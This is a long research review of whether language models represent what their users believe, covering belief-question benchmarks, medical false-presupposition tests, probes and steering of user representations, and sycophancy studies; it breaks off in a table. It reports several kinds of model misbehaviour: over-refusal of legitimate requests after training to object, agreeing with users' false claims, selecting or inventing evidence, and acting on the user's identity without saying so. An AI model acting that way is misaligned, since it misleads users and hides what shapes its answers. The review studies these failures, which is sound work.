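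James Zou, the senior author, concluded that language models "do not have a good mental model of the users". If he is right, the problem must be specific to users, since the newer models rarely made mistakes about Mary's beliefs. A more mundane explanation is that the models take the user's question as a request to check the belief. "Does Mary believe this?" is an ordinary comprehension question, but hardly anyone states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. Someone who seems to do so may well want to know whether they are right. Changing "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan takes this as a sign of superficial pattern matching, but the extra word also makes the question sound more like a request for a second opinion.

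### Doubts, memories and certainties

If models answer whether the user is right, their errors should depend on how the user expresses the belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested 18 expressions, including "believe", on ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Each statement and its question used the same expression, so the right answer was always yes.

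The gap between a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones averaged 28 points for the phrase "I believe that". It was 50 points for "I vaguely remember that" and 49 for "I am certain that". For "I seriously doubt that" it was -14 points, which means the models did better when the claim was false.

That reversal is good evidence of fact-checking. Suppose a user doubts that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, and asks the model whether they doubt it. A model that checks the claim would find it true and wrongly answer no, as if a true claim could not be doubted. If the claim were false, the same procedure would produce a yes, which would be correct only by luck. A model that was just less likely to say yes when a prompt contained something false would also have done worse on false claims when asked about doubt.

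A user's stated confidence affects accuracy mainly when it reaches 100%. In the five largest models, accuracy on both true and false claims stayed at 73% or more when users said they were 0% to 80% confident. At 100%, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims barely changed.

The large gap for "vaguely remember" may partly reflect the meaning of "remember". Like "know", it is usually factive, so arguably nobody can remember something that never happened. A model's answer of no may mean that the user has misremembered. The scoring counts this as an error, but a careful person might give the same answer.

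### Answering a different question

The models' written reasoning also suggests that they are fact-checking. In one case, a user supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B's reasoning starts, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." The model then correctly explains what is wrong with the history and answers no.

Nguyen and Salim had another language model classify 9,000 such pieces of reasoning. About 43% included fact-checking. On false claims, the final answer was right 25.1% of the time when the reasoning included fact-checking and 75.8% of the time when it didn't. Fact-checking may not have caused the errors, since something about a prompt could both trigger it and make the question harder.

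To test for a causal role, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on false claims.

| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
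| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Telling models not to fact-check helped with every kind of expression. With "believe", it raised the largest Qwen model's score from 33% to 96%. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B had little room to improve, since they already scored 97% and 93%. The weakness therefore varies widely between models, and size alone doesn't explain it.

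Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning that a model answers whether the claim is true when the question is whether the user believes it. They also looked for a mechanism. In all ten models, the last token of the prompt gave more attention to the claim when the model went on to answer wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. They then weakened the attention that the answer's tokens paid to the claim. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that sets how much answer token $i$ attends to claim token $j$, the attention weight becomes

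$$w_{ij} \propto e^{s_{ij} + \alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ below zero. At $\alpha = -2$, the claim's weight before rescaling falls to $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of what it was.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. No other model clearly benefited. Some already scored near the maximum, but two Qwen models averaging 58% and 65% had room to improve and hardly changed. The method still lets the prompt's own tokens attend to the claim, so a model may have assessed whether it was true before starting to answer. That would explain the failures, though Nguyen and Salim haven't established their cause.

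### What a correct answer requires

The errors could arise because models have no representation of what the user believes, or because they have one but answer a different question (task confusion). These results favour task confusion. Models mostly answered correctly once they were told not to fact-check, and that instruction gave them no new information about the user. They must already have had the information they needed, which counts strongly against the idea that they couldn't give the right answer.

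This is weaker evidence that the models represented a belief. The instruction includes the words "your job is not fact checking" and defines the job as answering the question about "the user's stated belief". That wording encourages the model to look back at what the user stated. The reminder about the stated belief can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction that requires fact-checking also contains it and lowers accuracy. But a model could follow the successful instruction just by comparing the question with the user's statement. A few lines of code that answered yes whenever the question repeated the statement would get every item right.

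Some models seem to do little more than notice that the question repeats the statement, and about 17% of the reasoning simply noted this. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B got the right answer because "the statement is already given as true". It confused belief with truth, as Gemma did over the Crusade, but this time the confusion led to an answer that was scored as correct.

The scores would also rise if the models became more likely to answer "yes" in general. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different places in the list of options and found no sign that models favoured a position, but this doesn't rule out a preference for the word itself. When they suppressed attention, they tested for that preference by asking questions about false claims, where the right answer was "no". They report no such test for the instruction.

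Failing a KaBLE question is therefore more informative than passing one. A failure shows that the model's view of the facts can override a belief the user has just stated, but a model could pass by attributing the belief to the user, by copying the user's words or by habitually saying yes.

A model that just copies the user's statement would fail if the question changed one part of it at a time. To test attitude, a user could say "I was told that paracetamol is safe for the liver" and ask "Do I believe that it is?" The model should answer that it can't tell. To test aspect, a user who thinks acetaminophen and paracetamol are different drugs could say "I believe that acetaminophen harms the liver" and ask "Do I believe that paracetamol does?" The model should answer no. There is some reason to expect models to have trouble with attitude. Dolan reports that when a user claimed to *know* something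 false, models rarely pointed out that this is impossible, although people treat knowledge and belief quite differently.

The multiple-choice format also keeps models from giving the best answer, which would acknowledge the user's belief and correct it. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot could reply, "Yes, you've said you do, but they're actually the same drug."

### When nobody asks about the belief

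A request for help may be based on a mistaken belief that the user never states. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a programmer whose program shows an error because it can't find a software package. The programmer assumes the package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, a separate setup with its own packages, so doing what the programmer asked won't fix the error.

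Software experts read 100 long conversations between real users and coding agents to find out how common such cases are. In 47 of them, the user's initial instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. In 22 of these, the agent followed the instruction literally, and in 16 it asked for clarification without questioning the user's understanding of the problem. The agent noticed the gap and acted on it in only nine of the 47 (19.1%).

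Of the 47 instructions, 23 contained something incorrect and the other 24 left something out, so not all of them reflect a false belief. The experts judged what the agents did, so an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it would count as having followed the instruction literally.

The main test in BASIS comes closer to separating these cases. It has 390 scenarios, written by a language model, in which a user makes a request because of a false belief. The scenarios cover software, culture, education and personal preferences. In one condition, a model gets separate prompts for the user's belief, the user's relevant background, and a solution. In another, it gets a single prompt to infer the belief and background and use them in its solution. A judge model scores the answers against checklists. The table shows the average score out of 100 across the four subject areas.

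| Model | Belief, asked separately | Solution, asked separately | Solution, using the inferred belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 |

All of these recent models gave better solutions when prompted to consider the user's mind. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gain, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26.0 when prompted to reason step by step with no mention of the user's beliefs. The belief and solution scores come from different checklists, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much information a model had but failed to use.

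The content of the belief also matters. Solutions generally improved when Ruan and colleagues supplied the correct belief and background, but average scores fell for every model tested when they supplied the belief and background of a user from a different scenario.

This is good evidence that models don't fully use what they could work out about a user. But it isn't clear that the improvement depends on attributing a belief. Every user in BASIS is wrong about something, so telling the model what the user believes also tells it where to look for the mistake. It would be useful to compare this with a prompt that said "Check whether this request rests on a false assumption", without mentioning the user's beliefs. If that helped as much, the models would need only to check the request. The checklists may also favour models that have written the belief down, because they require the model to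 refute a misconception explicitly. An agent that silently switched the programmer to the right environment would solve the problem but might lose points.

When GPT-5.6 Sol could read ten earlier turns of a conversation, its average score for solutions rose from 37.5 to 68.4, and its score for beliefs rose from 54.6 to 69.1. Those turns contain evidence about both the problem and the user, and the solutions may have improved more because of the evidence about the problem.

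### Questions that take something false for granted

A request can also reveal a mistake through what it presupposes, or takes for granted without asserting. A patient who had chemotherapy five years ago and asks "When will this chemotherapy pain end?" presupposes that the chemotherapy is causing the pain. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, tested seven models on 585 such questions, which cancer specialists had checked. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fully corrected 27.2% of the false presuppositions, and GPT-4o corrected 5.8%. The models are old, and the figures don't show how often models make this error in general, because all but two of the questions began as ones that a model had already failed.

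Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge without selecting them in this way. They put each claim to six models in five forms of increasing strength: a neutral question, a tentative suggestion, a question that treats the claim as established, a request for an article supporting it, and a demand for one. They ran every model both with extended reasoning and with little or no reasoning.

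Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level of wording. The models also agreed more with *true* claims as the wording became stronger. Ignorance alone would not produce that pattern, so the wording influenced their answers whether or not the claim was true.

However, other things change along the scale besides the firmness of the user's belief. A user who demands an article supporting a claim may be preparing for a debate, and a model might comply because the task is to write one. Comparing the neutral question with the milder presuppositions reduces this problem.

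The researchers also read the reasoning behind 240 answers in which two models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed some uncertainty. In 43%, it selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and about 12% involved invented evidence. This suggests that some of the failures aren't oversights. But expressing uncertainty falls well short of recognising that the user is wrong, and written reasoning may not include everything that shaped an answer.

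### Noticing the mistake and answering anyway

A chatbot may fail to correct a user because it doesn't detect the mistake, or it may detect the mistake and still answer as if the user were right. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *MedRedFlag*. They collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum, each with a reply from a clinician who corrected something in the question and steered the patient away from what they had asked. They tested five models on 100 of these questions.

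In an example modelled on the real questions, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red toe and asks how to take out a splinter. She needs to see a doctor urgently, because infections in diabetic feet can worsen quickly. GPT-5's reply includes a warning that if the toe is red "you should NOT try to remove the splinter yourself", followed by instructions for removing it. Under the study's criteria, this reply would count as both addressing and accommodating the false assumption.

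The table shows how often each model did each of these things. For the last two columns, the researchers gave the model a list of the false assumptions and told it to answer with them in mind.

| Model | Addressed | Accommodated | Addressed, given the list | Accommodated, given the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 99% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 95% | 39% |
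| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 98% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 92% | 49% |

GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61 of the 100 cases, since 88 and 73 add up to 161. Its main weakness was therefore acting on mistakes it had noticed. Llama more often failed to notice mistakes, or at least to mention them, and it accommodated far fewer once it had the list. But this drop probably overstates the role of detection, because the list also signals that the assumptions matter.

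In MedRedFlag, telling GPT-5 to identify false assumptions for itself before answering made almost no difference, and it still accommodated 72% of them. This seems to conflict with BASIS, where a similar prompt helped GPT-5.6 Sol a good deal, but the models and tasks differ. A better solution in BASIS usually gives users what they were trying to achieve. In MedRedFlag, the model has to withhold something the user explicitly asked for, which training to be helpful may discourage.

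The drug-name study by Chen and colleagues supports that explanation. When told only that they could refuse, GPT-4 rejected 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o rejected 31. In those cases the models could evidently find a reason to refuse without being told what to look for. The same permission had little effect on the two Llama models. When the prompt also cued them to recall the drug names, the smaller one refused most requests without giving the right reason, so a refusal alone is poor evidence that a model has identified the mistake.

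Pushing models to object more can make them object when they shouldn't. After Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini to refuse illogical requests, it complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems that check a question's presuppositions. They tend to reject presuppositions they can't prove, which makes their answers to ordinary questions worse. A test made up entirely of mistaken users would not reveal this problem, because a chatbot that corrected everybody would do very well on it.

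Even a model that detected and acted on every false presupposition might only be correcting the request, not tracking what the patient believes, since "Don't remove the splinter yourself" is advice about treating her toe. Sambara and colleagues drew their list of assumptions from what clinicians corrected rather than from what the patients said they believed. A better test would change the patient's belief and keep her injury the same. She might write, "I know this could be a serious infection, but I can't reach a doctor until tomorrow. How do I take the splinter out?" She would no longer need to be told about the danger, so a model that keeps track of her beliefs should focus its reply on getting her urgent care sooner and on what to do in the meantime.

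## What do models encode about the person they are talking to?

A model can learn from the message of the woman with the splinter that she is 67, takes insulin, and seems to think she can treat her red toe with tweezers. Her age and illness are user attributes, whereas what she thinks about the toe is a belief. Several groups have found attributes such as age in models' activations and shown that they affect replies. There is much less evidence about beliefs, and the most direct test so far is an experiment one researcher published on his blog.

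### Age, gender, education and class

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chat model, to read the model's estimate of the user's age, gender, education level and socioeconomic status. They showed these estimates to users on a dashboard, with controls for changing them. If the model mistook an adult for a schoolchild, the user could see the error and correct it inside the model without mentioning their age in the conversation.

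Changing what a probe reads is only worthwhile if the model's replies depend on it, which is hard to establish from behaviour alone. A question about grandchildren may get a different answer because the model infers that the user is old, or just because of the topic. *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, used causal mediation analysis to measure how much a change in the user's attributes shifted the model's internal representation, and how much a change in that representation then shifted the reply. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that the representation played a causal role in all the chatbots they tested.

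Outsiders can't inspect the activations of the leading closed models, but they can vary who the user appears to be. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the names and email addresses of 280 people, some real and some invented. Most effects were small. One of the largest was for Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training. When she appeared to be the user, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 5.0 points less confidence that it would act as it had just said it would. In a smaller comparison, 22 of 24 models reported less confidence to her than to users with ordinary Gmail addresses, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. In the main experiment, the models' reasoning referred to recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials. So a model can act on information about its user without writing it down, which is a good reason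 to look at activations.

### A decoder that answers questions

A probe for age can be trained to predict either the user's real age or the age the model takes them to be. The model's estimate is the better target for finding out what the model encodes, but nobody can look it up. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) infer such estimates from the model's responses in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research organisation Transluce. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, an answer in euros suggests that the model has taken them to be French. Choi and colleagues call this the model's revealed belief about the user.

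They used revealed beliefs to build a large training set:

1. They listed 80 attributes, such as how often the user exercises, with between 3 and 20 values each.
2. For each value, they generated background instructions that give it away ("someone who fits in exercise a few times each month"). They also generated questions whose answers should depend on the attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day.
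3. They ran the model on an instruction and a question together. A second model judged which value, if any, the reply took for granted.
4. They kept the example only if the reply assumed the right value, and did so more strongly than it would have without the instruction. This matters because models have defaults, such as assuming that a user lives in the USA.

They then trained a decoder, a copy of the model that takes in activations and answers questions about them in English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The decoder gets the activations from the user's question but not from the instruction that reveals the attribute, so it can't simply read the answer there.

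On real conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it seems to pick up the model's guess about the user more than the truth. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' real genders, so the choice of training labels matters in practice.

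Choi and colleagues also used the decoder to steer Llama. They adjusted Llama's activations until the decoder's answer changed, say from Switzerland to Lebanon, and checked whether Llama's replies changed too. The replies usually changed when they used a decoder that read every layer, but changed much less with one that read only a middle layer. Neither decoder was clearly more accurate, so this is another case where accurate decoding is poor evidence that a model uses the decoded information.

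In a further check of the decoder, Choi and colleagues found small groups of neurons (between 8 and 26) that influenced whether Llama took a user to be from France, India or South Korea, and increased their activations. The decoder's answers followed Llama's behaviour reasonably closely, although the decoder had not been trained on such interventions.

### A vector that carries the model's view

The decoder is large and slow to train. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted a smaller tool that could both read a model's view of its user and change it. Their method uses two frozen copies of the same model, which training doesn't alter. The "teacher" reads a conversation. The "student" never sees it but has to answer questions about the user as if it had.

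1. Holmov and colleagues show the model a conversation and ask it 13 multiple-choice questions about the user, covering things like gender, income, mood and trust in AI. They record the probability of each answer, averaged over several wordings and orders of the options. Call these probabilities $b$.
2. They run the teacher on the conversation alone and take its activations $h_T$ at the last token of one layer. A matrix $A$ compresses these 4,096 numbers to 128: $$v = A h_T$$
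3. They give the student one of the questions without the conversation. A second matrix $B$ writes the 128 numbers into the student's activations: $$\tilde{h}_S = h_S + B v$$
4. They adjust $A$ and $B$ until the student's answer probabilities $\hat{b}$ are as close as possible to $b$. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

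The vector $v$ is the student's only source of information about the conversation, so whatever the student gets right about this particular user must have come through $v$.

Holmov and colleagues used $v$ to compute steering directions in the usual way, for example from users the model takes to be male to users it takes to be female. They tested 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations per pair. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed 78% of answers to the new value. Steering by the same amount along a direction computed from the raw activations changed 21%, and steering in a random direction changed 13%. The advantage over raw activations was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points for OLMo-3-7B and 13 for Qwen3-8B.

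Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because the test counts changes in the answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the training set up $A$ and $B$ to control exactly those answers. Holmov and colleagues also give examples of free text changing, such as a film recommendation or the protagonist of a story, but they do not measure these changes. They also report that changing the model's view of a user's intentions affects how readily it refuses harmful requests.

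Steering isn't very selective either. On average, steering one attribute in Llama also changed the answers about each of the other twelve in 37% of cases. Steering the model to identify the user as a woman could also change its estimate of her income. This would be a serious problem for studying beliefs. If steering a model to attribute one mistake about paracetamol also made it attribute others about ibuprofen, researchers couldn't test whether its predictions followed from the attributed belief.

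Holmov and colleagues also compared probes trained on ordinary conversations with probes trained on prompts that put an artificial cue about the user before an unrelated task. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines two measures of accuracy and gives every value of an attribute equal weight. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Trained on cues, tested on cues | Trained on cues, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on conversations |
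|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The probes trained on cues were nearly perfect on other cues but much worse on real conversations. The same could easily happen with beliefs. A probe trained on users who write "I believe that the drugs are different" might detect that wording and miss the belief in a user who never states it and just takes paracetamol.

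### Attributes have no content

All these methods concern what the model believes about the user. The 13 questions allow about 2.8 million combinations of answers, but none of them records a claim that the user takes to be true. One attribute comes fairly close, because it describes whether a user seeks truth, confirmation or persuasion. A user who seeks confirmation presumably has a belief they want the model to confirm, but the attribute doesn't record which one.

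Choi and colleagues' framework is broader and includes "knowledge of a particular fact" as a possible attribute, though the attributes they describe testing are things like gender, occupation and religion. Religion is a borderline case because being Catholic involves having beliefs. But "Catholic" is one label from a list, and many Catholics reject some of what their Church teaches.

Models also seem to infer users' political orientation. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a chatbot. Models mirrored a user's politics more in their explanations only if they could accurately infer the user's beliefs from the conversation, which is good evidence that they use such inferences. However, a model could slant an explanation using only a general label like "left-wing", without representing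 what the user thinks about a particular tax.

In some cases, a model may also seem to attribute a belief to a user when it has encoded only the user's attributes. Laypeople are more likely than pharmacists to be confused about drug names. A model that encodes "layperson" might therefore tell every layperson who mentions paracetamol or acetaminophen that they are the same drug, and would seem to have recognized our user's confusion. To rule this out, a test would need two users with the same attributes, only one of whom is confused, and perhaps a confused pharmacist as well.

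Adding beliefs to the list of attributes would not get very far, because people can believe indefinitely many things, while attributes such as continent and income level have a limited number of values. Holmov and colleagues could add a fourteenth question, "Does this user think that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug?", but it would not cover a user who is wrong about something else. A vector that worked for beliefs outside its training would have to combine the attitude of believing with a proposition it was not trained on.

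The labels would also be less reliable. Holmov and colleagues get theirs by asking the model directly, but many models, when asked what a user believes, answer whether the belief is true. Revealed beliefs look more promising. Choi and colleagues had success with prompts such as a request for a hypothetical obituary of the user, which requires the model to assign the user a gender. For the liver message, one could ask the model to write the user's diary for that evening. If the diary expresses relief at having avoided acetaminophen, the model has written from the user's point of view rather than its own, provided that it answers a neutral question about the names correctly.

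### An experiment on the user's belief

In the blog study *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, Harshil Kamdar (2025) looked for the user's belief itself in one small model, a compressed version of Qwen3-8B. Nobody seems to have published a larger replication.

Kamdar started with 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as that honey goes bad or that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. GPT-5-mini played a user who accepted the claim, rejected it or was unsure. It was supposed to make the user's stance clear in the first message without using a phrase like "I believe". The conversation then went off topic for three to six turns before the user asked a neutral question about the claim. There were four conversations for each claim and stance, or 1,452 in total.

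He trained one probe to predict whether the claim was true and another to predict the user's stance, and tested both on claims left out of training. Because each claim came with all three stances, a probe that detected only whether honey goes bad could not predict what the user thought about honey. For comparison, he trained classifiers that used only the words in the text. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions at the end of the user's first and last messages.

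| Prediction | First message: probe | First message: words only | Last message: probe | Last message: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | 80.2 | 58.8 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| What is the user's stance? | 93.1 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 57.9 |

After the first message, the words alone are nearly enough to make the prediction, so the probe's 93.1% doesn't show much. The result after the detour is more informative, because the user has been talking about something else and is now asking a neutral question. The probe still scores 24 points higher than a prediction from the words alone.

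Kamdar then stopped the final token from attending to the user's first message, in every layer and head, and trained new probes on the altered activations. Accuracy in predicting the user's stance fell to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common stances. Accuracy in predicting whether the claim was true stayed above 80%.

The second figure mainly shows that the block hadn't simply corrupted the activations. It is weaker evidence that the model separates its user's belief from the truth, because the model can judge the claim from the final question alone, whereas the user's stance came from the first message.

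Other research gives some reason to doubt that the separation always holds. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truthfulness probe on Qwen2.5-7B at the first turn, kept it fixed, and found that its readings tracked the answer the model kept after the user spoke again. The paper also cites an experiment in which one model's assertion shifted a second model's representation of whether a claim was true. The finding in the title of *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), which mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, is a reason for caution about using a factuality probe late in a conversation if it was trained on something else. Kamdar's probes avoid the worst of this problem because he trained and tested them at the same point in the conversation.

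### Retrieval or a standing record?

Kamdar takes the blocking result to mean that the model retrieves the user's stance when needed, much as the lookback mechanism retrieves a character's belief in a story, instead of carrying a record of it through the conversation. This is persuasive because the final token could still attend to everything after the first message, including any reply in which the model had said that honey keeps for years. If the model had been updating a summary of the user's views, the final token should have been able to pick it up from one of those later tokens. Kamdar points out that the result doesn't prove that no such record exists, only that a linear probe can't easily find one at that point.

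However, "retrieval" could mean two things. A transformer keeps what it computed at earlier tokens, and later tokens can attend to it. The model could therefore compute the user's stance while processing the first message and store the result there, which would be a standing record kept in one place. Or it could recompute the stance at the end from what the user wrote. Blocking attention to the first message would prevent both. To distinguish them, one could replace only the late-layer activations at the first message with those from a user with the opposite stance. If the final reading changed, the model would probably be retrieving a stance it had already computed.

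A user who changes their mind would provide another test, and the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues built with planned changes of mind would suit it well. Suppose a user accepts that honey doesn't spoil, and researchers then block attention to the turn where they accept it. A model that relies on retrieval should go back to attributing the old belief to the user, while one that keeps a running summary should still attribute the new one. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum study of Llama 3.2-3B, found that the model's estimate of one attribute, the user's age, adapts quickly when the user changes partway through, but either retrieval or a running summary could produce that.

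Attributing a belief to someone doesn't seem to require keeping a running record of it. You can know for years that a friend is afraid of dogs and think of it only when somebody suggests visiting a kennel. A chatbot has even less need to keep track of what its user thinks, because it can draw on the whole conversation unless the conversation gets too long. But the information it retrieves must pass the use test, for instance by letting it predict that a user who threw out some old honey will be surprised to read about edible honey from an ancient tomb.

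### Is there a direction for "the user believes"?

Kamdar also tried steering the model by adding the difference between the activations for users who accepted a claim and those for users who rejected it, at the layer where his probe worked best. This had no reliable effect on the tone or length of the answers, but those are rather indirect measures. A better test would be whether the model stopped correcting the user or changed its prediction of what the user would do next. He also tried patching activations, but that produced garbled text, and he suspects a bug that he hadn't tracked down.

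To find out why steering failed, Kamdar computed an accept-minus-reject direction for each claim and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was about 0.15. He concludes that a model of this size probably has no easily accessible "user belief" subspace.

That conclusion may be too strong. His probe scored 81.7% on claims it had never seen, which it could hardly have done unless different claims had something in common. A small cosine is compatible with that. Suppose that each claim's direction $d_i$ has length 1 and consists of a part $c$ that all claims share and a part $n_i$ of its own, and that the claims' own parts are unrelated to one another and to $c$. An average cosine of 0.15 then means that $|c|^2 = 0.15$ and $|n_i|^2 = 0.85$. In the average over all 121 claims the separate parts largely cancel:

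$$|\bar{d}|^2 \approx 0.15 + \frac{0.85}{121} \approx 0.157$$

The shared part now makes up about 96% of the total. With only four conversations for each claim and stance, some of what looks specific to a claim may also be noise. So Kamdar's figures are consistent with a common direction that is small compared with the other differences between conversations. If he steered along the average, they also suggest that the low cosine didn't cause the steering to fail.

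Even a common direction might not represent belief. Users who accept a claim and users who reject it also differ in whether they affirmed it earlier in the conversation, and the probe could be detecting that. The conversations also include only one person whose view the probe could detect, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model tracks who holds a belief. Adding a second person could test this. For example, a user might say of a brother, "He keeps telling me that honey goes bad, but I've got a jar from 2009 and it's fine." A probe for the user's belief should indicate that the user rejects the claim, whereas a probe for affirmed claims might indicate the brother's view.

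A model's representation of its user might also involve more than one direction. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* describes users in terms of their knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that models encode these personas in subspaces of several dimensions. Probing or steering along a single direction would read or change only part of such a representation.

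It also isn't obvious that a propositional attribution needs a common direction. An interpretationist wouldn't require one. A representationalist in Fodor's tradition would require some part of the state to stand for believing and to recur whatever the user believes, but that part could be a tag that binds a claim to the user, like the tags that bind Carla to her coffee, rather than a fixed direction added to the activations.

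Still, attributing different beliefs must involve something in common, because users constantly make claims that no model has seen before. A model that had learned "this user thinks honey spoils" and "this user thinks the drugs are different" as two unrelated facts could not attribute a new belief. The common element could be the process that produces the attribution, such as a set of attention heads, rather than any part of the resulting activations. Researchers who compared only those activations would then miss it.

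### Two agents in separate subspaces

There is some evidence that training on text-like data can make a model track each party to an exchange separately. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by two artificial agents. Each agent receives a symbol from the other, emits one in return, and updates a hidden memory state according to probabilistic rules. The transformer is given only the symbols and learns to predict the next one.

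To predict well, an observer should estimate which hidden state each agent is in. Ehrlich and colleagues call this estimate a belief state, and they define it as a probability distribution over the hidden states, given all the symbols so far. They prove that if the estimates for the two agents start out independent, they stay independent. Leaving out a technicality about whose turn it is, the probability of any pair of hidden states $r$ and $s$ is then just a product:

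$$\eta_t(r, s) = \eta_t^{R}(r)\,\eta_t^{S}(s)$$

This saves a lot of space. If each agent has ten possible states, there are 100 pairs, and storing a probability for every pair takes 99 numbers (the last one follows because they add up to 1). Storing a separate list for each agent takes only 9 + 9 = 18.

The transformers learned to use this. A linear probe recovered the estimates for both agents almost perfectly from the last layer, and each agent had its own subspace. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the contents of one agent's subspace with those from a different sequence, the model's predictions changed almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and the ideal effect, though it didn't work for every pair of agents they tried. In Belief Self-Distillation, by contrast, changing one attribute of a user affected the others 37% of the time.

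This makes it more plausible that predicting conversations could lead a chatbot to store information about the user and the assistant in different places, which would help with the holder test. But these machines are very different from chatbots, and Ehrlich and colleagues present their results as groundwork for studying pretrained models. They also prove that *any* sequence of paired symbols can be described as two agents reacting to each other, so a neat division into two subspaces wouldn't show that a model takes either party to have a mind.

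The word "belief" is also misleading here, much as it was with the counselling system PUMA, because a belief state belongs to the transformer and is about an agent. The agents have no beliefs of their own, since their hidden states don't represent the world as being one way or another. This would be belief attribution only if an agent's hidden state were the agent's own record of how things are, and that record could be wrong.

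It should be possible to build such an agent. Suppose the sequence also shows a light switching between red and green, and one agent sees the light only some of the time and acts on the colour it last saw. The transformer's input includes every change. If the transformer's subspace for that agent encodes "red" after the light has turned green, and editing that encoding changes its predictions of what the agent will do but not of what the light will do, then the transformer represents the agent's record separately from the light's actual colour. That would still be only registration, unless the agent could also form its record from what the other agent tells it.

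## Does sycophancy depend on the belief being the user's?

To test whether a model agrees because of what its user believes, researchers can keep the claim fixed and change who believes it. A user could write "I think paracetamol and acetaminophen are different drugs", "My neighbour thinks they're different drugs" or "A textbook says they're different drugs". If the model agrees equally often in each case, attributing the belief to the user plays no part in its agreement. If it agrees more often with the first version, the cause might be the user's belief, the word "I", or an assumption that users tend to be right.

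### The same opinion from someone else

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with six models, using questions that have no agreed answer or that leave out information. In one task, the model read part of a conversation, such as a negotiation, and gave the probability of a particular outcome, such as a deal. A neutral prompt would state as fact that both sides were willing to compromise. A second version would say that a named person, such as Emma, believed there would be a deal for that reason. A third would replace "Emma believes" with "I believe". The other tasks asked whether an action was moral and whether people would find it socially acceptable.

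They measured how far each change moved the model's log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave. On this scale, going from 50% to 65% is about as big a step as going from 90% to 94%. The last column shows what a probability of 50% would become after a shift from third party to user.

| Model | Neutral prompt to third party | Third party to user | 50% would become |
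|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
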